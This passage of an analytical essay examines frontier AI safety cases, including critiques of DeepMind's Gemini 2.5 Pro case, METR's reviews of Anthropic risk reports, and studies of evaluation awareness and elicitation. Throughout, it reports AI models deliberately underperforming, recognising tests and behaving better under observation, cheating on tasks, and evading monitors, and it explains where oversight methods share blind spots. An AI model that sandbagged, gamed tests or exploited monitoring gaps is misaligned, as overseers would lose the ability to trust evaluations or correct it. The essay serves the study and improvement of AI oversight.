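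The "or" also makes the case easier to pass. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each set of tests misses its target ability 20% of the time, and that the misses are independent. A model with both abilities will pass 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²) if poor results on either set are enough, but only 4% of the time (0.2²) if it must do poorly on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, which is reassuring if the misses are independent. But a model that recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose would do poorly on both sets for the same reason, so the second set might add no evidence.

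The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted half of them. For example, DeepMind conceded that a model might act too fast for its overseers, write code that people cannot understand, or receive weaker oversight than an employee because close oversight is expensive. DeepMind considered such doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the residual risk or explain why anyone should accept that risk.

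The reviewers found the evidence for the first premise thin. DeepMind labels its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but they found no formal threat model, worked example or case study, only a short paragraph of assertions about the historical record. The comparison with employees also assumes that companies will watch AI agents as closely as they watch people, and that agents and people are similar enough for the same oversight to work. But an AI agent can produce more work than anyone can check, and many copies of it can share the same flaw.

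The "expert consensus" on situational awareness consists of only two sources. One of them, a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm, and they give two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Neither case required exceptional stealth, because the people involved had access to a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed.

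CrowdStrike's outage was severe by the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but Knight Capital's loss fell below it. Perhaps neither was severe by DeepMind's looser standard of significant harm to humanity.

If the CrowdStrike outage does count, it refutes DeepMind's literal claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. But an accident is weaker evidence against DeepMind's reasoning, which is about sabotage. Engineers release a vast number of changes, so a rare disaster shows only that one of them happened to hit a gap in the controls. A saboteur has to find such a gap on purpose and avoid suspicion while preparing to use it. Fear of punishment also deters sabotage, but it can't prevent an honest mistake.

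The accident is still relevant to sabotage, because the checks that passed CrowdStrike's update examined the file, not its author's motives. If an insider had written the same faulty file deliberately, it would presumably have passed too. The insider would have needed to know the system well, but not to be especially good at concealment. There is also no good reason to assume that fear of punishment would deter an AI model. DeepMind's premise about oversight therefore remains unproven, though the outage does not refute it.

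A better counter-example would be someone who meant to evade oversight, such as Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale. The reviewers mention the bank in an appendix but do not describe what happened. In 2008, it lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that Kerviel had hidden behind fictitious trades. He wanted to make profits, not to ruin the bank, but he deliberately deceived his supervisors, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that his deception was itself a case of top human-level stealth, which can't be settled without a definition of that term.

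DeepMind could leave accidents out of the safety case by claiming only that the model cannot cause severe harm *through scheming*. The safety case would then give no assurance against accidents that an AI system causes without scheming. The reviewers imagine one such accident, in which the agent needs only the ability to write code. An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it, but an ordinary rise in traffic then brings down cloud services for airlines and hospitals.

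### How much the tests show

The reviewers judged the test results by their weight of evidence, the measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found the numbers too subjective to publish, partly because the tests overlap, so they used a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation instead.

| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
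| The tests measure the ability that matters in real use. | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests. | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use. | Weak | Weak |

The most informative stealth tests were those on covering tracks and evading a monitor. Poor results on the long strategic task are harder to interpret, because a model could also fail by planning badly. The reviewers count the two remaining tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In the test on steering decisions, current models swayed people without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, although this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

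Nine of the eleven awareness tests check nearly the same thing, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. To see how much this matters, suppose, again with invented figures, that an aware model would fail each distinct test half the time and an unaware model would always fail. Failing eleven independent tests would then be 2,048 (2¹¹) times as likely for an unaware model as for an aware one, while failing three would be only eight (2³) times as likely.

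DeepMind also observed only what the model did, not what it knew, and more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. A model might fail to change the configuration file because it did not understand its situation, because it was bad at using the tools, or because it understood and chose not to act. DeepMind acknowledges that a model could underperform deliberately, but the reviewers say DeepMind took no measures to detect or prevent this.

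### Which faults better testing could repair

The reviewers combine their criticisms into three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The counter-cases concern the tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the organisation that runs the model. None is an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. Sorting the main faults by what would repair them shows how much DeepMind could fix with more testing.

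| Fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Most of the awareness tests check nearly the same thing. | More varied tests, including some that run over several sessions |
| The comparison with humans uses very few people. | More volunteers |
| DeepMind mostly tested the model alone. | Tests of the full system, with its tools and memory |
| The model may have underperformed on purpose. | Stronger efforts to draw out its abilities, though some doubt would remain |
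| Key terms have no definition. | Definitions, and a claim limited to what the argument covers |
| Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumes. | Evidence from trials of the staff and monitors that do the overseeing |
| Severe harm may not require both abilities. | A different argument |

Better testing could deal with the first three faults and reduce the fourth. The others lie in the premises, and the last seems the most serious. Even conclusive proof that the model has no situational awareness would be of little use if the supporting software can tell the model what it needs to know, or if the model can cause severe harm by mistake.

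The reviewers' third counter-case covers faults that no test of the model could reveal. A developer that updates a model without strictly controlling changes cannot assume that earlier test results apply to the new version. Commercial pressure may lead managers to weaken oversight. Staff may also use the model to write code for monitors and safety tests, and a misaligned model could then weaken the checks on its successors. Like aviation and nuclear regulators, the reviewers want evidence of how the company manages these dangers.

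Some of the same team later tried to build on DeepMind's work. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They use DeepMind's case as one component of a new safety case, but withdraw its warrant about oversight instead of inheriting it. That seems right, because an assumption about oversight at Google is not evidence about oversight at a robotics company.

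### Reviewers with more access

DeepMind's reviewers had to guess at much of what they wanted to know. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has had more access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models. Anthropic uses these reports to argue that the risk is low, so they play much the same role as safety cases.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. METR had interviewed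 only one of them by the time it published the review.

The checklist exposed an error. Anthropic argued partly that staff and monitors could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and would notice signs of sabotage there. But if training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published report would have had little chance of finding this error.

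An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, a few of them new. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but remained worried that the model might recognise tests without writing that it had.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, exists in two versions because Anthropic revised its report after reading the first. METR had asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. In the second version, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on misalignment from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and neglected earlier stages of training. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce dangerous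 goals.

In both versions, METR was "uncertain" whether the model could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests, a question that bears on the sensitivity premise. Anthropic considered such concealment very unlikely. METR suspected that the model could tell many of the test scenarios were artificial. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, and took this and other misbehaviour as a sign that Anthropic's assessment might have missed similar problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

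METR also criticised the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. Five had originally given a more positive answer, including two who thought the model could already do this. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR was concerned that the follow-up had pressured them.

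In the summary of its review, METR (2026) admits that it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR would probably have disagreed with it based on the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A system can be safe enough even when its safety case is poor, so DeepMind's reviewers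 could have shown at most that the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor.

In all these reviews, METR responded to an argument that the developer had chosen. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead presents METR's own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

Reviewers with more access have not always been more independent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report but didn't, and METR wants to limit such powers to redactions. Anthropic had the same right over a review of the misalignment section of its August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic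 made no redactions.

METR reviewed the same report's section on automated R&D, with extensive access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can see little of the evidence behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anyone can compare the reviewers' objections to DeepMind's safety case with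 the published argument, but those reviewers never learned what oversight the company had in place.

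## Does the choice of method determine what is found?

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model lacked abilities it would need to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers studied the tools, staff and procedures around the model, and found ways in which it might cause severe harm without those abilities. It is tempting to conclude that people simply find what their methods lead them to find. That conclusion mixes up three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

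- Methods are selective. Each can detect some kinds of danger and not others.
- Analysts vary. People who apply similar methods to the same system get different results.
- Tests can be reactive. The testing itself changes how the system behaves.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two social science terms to AI, and they help distinguish these claims. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if different evaluators get consistent results from it. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are reliable but not valid. Variation between analysts is a reliability problem, while selective and reactive tests cause validity problems, which would remain even if everyone running the tests agreed perfectly.

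### Three methods, one AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods from traditional safety engineering to one imagined case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They looked for ways that people could lose control, which they define as no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company on public documents and assumed it already had sensible safeguards, such as activity logs, human review of code and restricted environments for agents.

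They passed over some better-known techniques. Analysts who use fault trees, for example, trace an accident back to the parts that failed, so they can miss accidents caused by interactions between parts that all work. There was little data for numerical risk models, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check the plan for a system. They take a written description of how people intend to keep control and work out who is responsible for each action, what information those people receive and how they coordinate with others. AI companies do not publish a single description like this, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found mostly gaps in responsibility. In the documents, someone has the authority to widen a model's use before an audit, but no one has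 a matching authority to narrow it. The documents also describe controls on what an agent can access, but not who writes the rules those controls enforce. Companies may have filled such gaps internally without publishing how.

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for when a command, or the lack of one, would be unsafe. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' examples, the safety staff order an agent to shut down only after it has done the damage. The staff may have made the right decision but been delayed by a slow approval procedure or a warning that sat in a queue. The fault lies in the design, so repairing a broken part would not help.

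Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find dangers that build up through ordinary work. They list the main activities, map how each depends on the others, and ask what happens if several vary within normal limits at the same time. In the imagined company, exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken oversight, and for the same reasons. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. Even a careful reviewer then tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

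Carlucci and colleagues think the methods work best together, in the order STECA, STPA, FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. With STECA, they found that nobody is assigned to keep the rules up to date, and with FRAM they described how controls might drift when nobody does. With STPA, they found that a late warning can make intervention useless. The FRAM map showed that warnings would be late because the monitors examine an agent's session after it ends, and by then a reviewer may already have accepted the code.

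This is good evidence that the choice of method affects what is found, because the same team studied the same case and got a different class of finding from each method. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies, since Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions and did not confirm that any of the hazards exists in practice. They also name a limitation of FRAM, in which analysts assume that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An analyst who keeps to that assumption will not find an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

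### What a single prompt cannot reveal

Tests of the model itself are just as selective. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. It often leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how an attack would lead to harm. But none of the three systems methods could replace such a score, because a diagram of a company's controls does not show whether its model can write a working cyberattack.

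In November 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had faulted safety tests that consist of a single prompt. The criticism comes from Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which makes recommendations based on the company's own experience and argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Ryan quotes the passage on single prompts in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

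The newspaper Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user works towards a romance scam by claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

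Testing with longer conversations would not correct a badly chosen measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide could get a perfect score for refusals while failing a person in crisis, so Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. More broadly, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested.

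### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

Several teams have to assess the same system separately to show how much the findings depend on the analyst. The European project ASSURANCE did this between 1998 and 2001, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. Seven teams analysed the risks of a plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. They came from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and the British regulator HSE, and two further institutions compared their work.

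The organisers tried to give the teams the same starting point. The teams received the same documents, visited the site, asked its staff questions and agreed on some common assumptions. Each team then identified and ranked the hazards in its own way before calculating the risks. The teams also assessed a common set of accidents so that their results could be compared. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and the table gives the lowest and highest estimates for some of these accidents.

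| Accident | Lowest estimate (per million years) | Highest estimate (per million years) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 0.4 | 13 | 33 |
| Rupture of the main refrigerated tank | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 13 | 8,000 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 0.0015 | 4.7 | about 3,100 |
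| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 0.15 | 2,100 | 14,000 |

The teams' estimates of how often the truck-unloading arm would fail ranged from about once in seven million years to about once in 480 years. For a ruptured tank on a ship, their estimates of how far the ammonia would travel before falling to a set concentration ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Many of the differences came from ordinary choices. To estimate how often the truck-unloading arm would fail, two teams both multiplied a general failure rate by the number of deliveries. One assumed ten deliveries a year and 6.8 failures per million deliveries, which gives 68 failures per million years. The other assumed 20 deliveries a year and 0.05 failures per million deliveries, which gives one. Teams included anything from 10 to 1,000 metres of the same feed pipe in their calculations. Some took different numbers from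 the same data source.

Despite this, the six teams agreed on a good deal. All of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of the common accidents, and four put the ship-unloading arm at the top. All six also found the risk to the surrounding population too high, although the organisers had invented a denser population than the real one. For an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. These were all above the tolerable limit of ten, but the teams would have disagreed about whether the risk was tolerable if the limit had been 200.

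The seventh team counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, since one or two failures would be enough, and the ship-unloading arm among the least likely, since that required four. This nearly reversed the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the team counting barriers without considering how strong they were. The choice of method did determine the ranking here, but the seventh team's method had an identifiable flaw, so its ranking deserves less trust.

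According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all seven teams identified the most important hazards, though they differed substantially in the details. This agreement would be surprising if the hazards were merely products of the analysts' methods. But it doesn't prove the list was complete, because seven competent teams with the same documents could all overlook the same thing, and the project had no later accident to check against. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn that techniques differ greatly in how well they identify hazards for accident prevention.

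A reader also cannot rely on one team's statement of its uncertainty. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Analysts of frontier AI have less data than these teams had, since no database lists how often AI agents evade their monitors. Carlucci and colleagues think other analysts would plausibly draw their imagined company differently and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are designed to open analysts' judgements to inspection.

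### When a model recognises the test

An ammonia tank behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when watched if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

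A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, or may behave the same anyway. To look for an effect on behaviour, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It was done in a couple of days and compares results on only one task, with an unusually blunt hint. Still, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that hint would have underestimated its cheating on the task by a factor of about five.

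Anthropic has its own measure of how often test awareness affects the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. An investigator reviews records of safety audits using tools that read the model's internal states, and another AI model judges whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. By this measure it did so in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% figure therefore gives a reason to doubt the audit's results but no way to correct them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 models voiced suspicion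 of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to interpret the reduction in scheming that Feakins and colleagues cite from OpenAI and Apollo Research. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training models to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The training may have made o3 more honest,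 better behaved when it thinks it is being tested, or both.

Even how much evaluation awareness researchers find depends on how they measure it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal and written signals hardly matched across prompts.

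One explanation is that models often recognise tests without mentioning it. Another is that the classifier partly detects the kind of text, since exam questions do not look like casual chat. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal activity in the "test" direction made it more likely to write that it was being tested, so the signal has some connection with what the model writes. Either way, a developer who only counts suspicious remarks could badly underestimate the problem. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such remarks were so common that the evaluator's tests had become unreliable.

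### How hard the testers try

A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Earlier researchers measured evaluation awareness by choosing five questions that worked well with one model and putting them to all the others. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model and found that the fixed set could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The best and worst of their 12 models differed by only 0.13, so a poor choice of questions could easily change the ranking.

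More effort can make a larger difference when a model has a hidden ability. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. But some extra training on a few good examples of the task often restored the skill in full.

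This is encouraging for testers who can retrain a model and have good examples to use. It is less encouraging for a dangerous task that no one knows how to do well, because there may be no good examples. Ryan's summary of Anthropic's recommendations includes a warning that even the format of a question can change the results, such as whether it is multiple-choice and how the options are ordered.

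Elicitation differs helpfully from evaluation awareness because a model that completes a dangerous task even once without cheating has at least some ability to do it, whatever the testers did to encourage it. Failure shows only that those testers did not get the model to do the task with those techniques. Extra effort can therefore correct an underestimate of the model's ability without creating a new one, provided that any extra training does not teach the skill from scratch.

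### Are findings only products of method?

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how far observation depends on what the observer already believes. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees a man watching a swinging iron bar with a mirror attached. The man says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor sees the same objects as the man but cannot see a measurement without knowing the theory behind it.

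Duhem also concluded that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, including assumptions about the instruments, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. Similarly, poor results on a capability test could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and the testers failed to draw it out.

Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), went further and argued that theory shapes seeing itself. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Brahe, who believes the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler, who believes the Earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary Sun. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), described the discovery of Uranus in similar terms. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers saw Uranus at least 17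 times and took it for a star. William Herschel then noticed through a better telescope that it looked like a disc, but even he first announced it as a comet.

Expectations clearly limited what these astronomers found, since they mistook Uranus for a star. But their observations still contained information about a real object, and astronomers later used some of the old records to work out the planet's orbit.

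The sociologist John Law goes further in *After Method* (2004), arguing that research methods help to make the realities they describe. One of his main examples comes from Annemarie Mol's study of a Dutch hospital, where staff dealt with diseased leg arteries in several ways. In the consulting room the disease was pain on walking, while under a pathologist's microscope it was a thickened artery wall. The two did not always coincide, and staff had to do practical work to treat them as one disease. Law concludes that different practices produce different, overlapping realities. He does not think researchers can make up any reality they like, and he stresses how much work it takes to make one hold together.

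Law's view fits some parts of AI safety quite well. Somebody has to decide what counts as "severe harm" before anyone can find that a model is incapable of it, and that decision affects which models a company releases. Developers also retrain models that do badly in tests, so the tests help shape the next model. And when Fable 5.2 cheats less because a prompt mentions a benchmark, the test has produced some of the good behaviour it records. But the comparison that revealed this was also a test, and both of its figures describe real behaviour, one with the hint and one without. The 7% figure was measured with the hint, so it would be a mistake to use it as a prediction for people who do not give the hint.

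A method is limited if it sometimes misses certain dangers, but it can still provide strong evidence when it reports one. Suppose that a test detects a certain danger only 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The test misses most cases, but an alarm is 30 times as likely if the danger is real, so the alarm is strong evidence. Showing that a method limits what is found therefore does not show that its findings are only products of the method. To defend that stronger claim, a critic would have to show that the method is just as likely to report the danger when it is absent as when it is present.

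Agreement between methods provides another reason to reject the stronger claim. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking discusses small dense bodies that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. Scientists wondered whether the instrument had created them. A fluorescence microscope, which works on different physical principles, showed the same arrangement of spots. Hacking argues that it would be an absurd coincidence for two unrelated processes to produce identical patterns if nothing real lay behind them. William Wimsatt had already stated the general principle in a 1981 essay, which calls a thing robust if people can detect it by several independent means.

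Hacking's argument is convincing when two methods detect the same thing, but safety cases usually rely on methods that both detect nothing. If two microscopes show the same pattern, the obvious explanation is that the pattern is real. If both show an empty slide, the slide may be empty, but it may also hold something too small for either microscope to detect, in which case it is no coincidence that both missed it.

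### When two methods share a blind spot

Wimsatt knew that independence can fail. One of his examples concerns mathematical models of whether natural selection acts on whole groups of animals. Many of these models gave the result that it rarely does, which made the conclusion look robust. The biologist Michael Wade then traced the matching results to simplifying assumptions the models shared.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for safety. Suppose that two methods each miss 20% of unsafe systems. If their misses are independent, both methods miss only 4%, as in the earlier example of DeepMind's two sets of tests. Now suppose instead that 15% of unsafe systems lie in a shared blind spot, where neither method can detect them. To reach its total of 20%, each method must also miss 5 percentage points out of the remaining 85. If those other misses are independent, the share of unsafe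 systems that gets past both methods is

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.05 ÷ 0.85)² ≈ 0.153, or 15.3%.

Each method has the same sensitivity as before, so testing the methods one at a time would not reveal the difference. The table starts from a 10% probability that the system is unsafe and assumes no false alarms, as in the earlier calculation for a single method.

| Methods that find nothing | Remaining risk if misses are independent | Remaining risk with the shared blind spot |
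|---|---|---|
| One | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Two | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Three | 0.09% | 1.6% |

The second method cuts the risk to a fifth if the misses are independent, but removes only about a quarter of it with the shared blind spot. Further methods with the same blind spot add almost nothing, because they can never bring the risk below 1.6%. The developer does better if the methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the ideal case, two methods that each miss 20% of unsafe systems miss different ones, so together they catch them all. This explains why Carlucci and colleagues chose methods that look for different things.

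Shared blind spots are easy to create by accident. DeepMind's two sets of tests would share one if the model recognised both as tests. Teams that work from the same public documents will miss whatever companies leave out of them. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to help with all three of their analyses, and warn that this can skew which hazards an analyst considers. They checked the output themselves, but it is easier to reject a bad suggestion than to notice a hazard the language models left out.

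### Planted faults and different methods

Developers can plant faults to estimate one method's sensitivity, and also to look for a blind spot shared by two methods. Two teams using different methods search for the same planted faults without seeing each other's results, and the developer counts how many faults both teams miss. Suppose the developer plants 100 faults and each team misses 20. If both teams miss about four of the same faults, the misses look independent. If they both miss about 15, the methods probably share a blind spot. Small trials are much less informative. With 20 planted faults, the expected number missed by both teams is about one if the misses are independent and about three if the methods share the blind spot. Even with the shared blind spot, the number missed by both would be one or zero about a sixth of the time.

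Hacking describes a version of this technique that microscopists use. They draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it until it is invisible to the naked eye, and look at it through a microscope. If they see the right letters in the right squares, they know that the letters aren't artifacts of the microscope, because they made the grid.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in an automatic scoring system, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams discovered what the model was doing. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not. One experiment with four teams cannot establish how sensitive such audits are in general, but it suggests that people who can only talk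 with a model may miss a fault that others can find.

Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern, since Business Standard reports that it tested its monitoring systems on recorded incidents as well as simulated ones. Recorded incidents are more realistic, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

The most useful remedy for reactive tests is to measure the reaction. Developers can run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. They can also use Li and colleagues' benchmark to find which of their tests are easiest to recognise, then make those more realistic. Neither step is enough alone, since a model might recognise both versions of a task and behave well in both. Evidence that does not depend on a test scenario, such as records of use after release, would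 avoid this problem.

Anthropic does not want to rely on behavioural tests alone. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that it is making its tests more realistic but also intends to keep parallel lines of argument. In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four reasons to think that its models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It cites its experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

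Four reasons are better than one to the extent that different things would make them fail. If the earlier models also recognised their tests, the company's experience with them could be misleading in the same way as its latest assessment. The details of how it trained the current models are less exposed to this problem, because they concern what the company did and not only how a model behaved under observation. But even methods with nothing technical in common can miss the same problem if the people who choose them all hope that the system will pass.

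## Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

A developer who hopes that a system will pass can run good tests and still reach the wrong conclusion, because someone has to choose which results to look for, which to believe and which to include in the safety case. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks that safety cases make this problem worse. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

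In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she goes further and claims that people can always find an argument for a system's safety, even if the system is dangerous. That is true of arguments nobody checks, but less true of a safety case that meets Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for discriminating evidence, because the maker of an unsafe system could seldom supply such evidence truthfully.

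### Good tests, badly chosen

Confirmation bias is a different problem from a weak test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe and that five independent tests are available. An unsafe system passes each test 60% of the time, and a safe system always passes. A reviewer who reads about two passes, and assumes that the developer ran only those two tests, will calculate a 3.8% chance that the system is unsafe.

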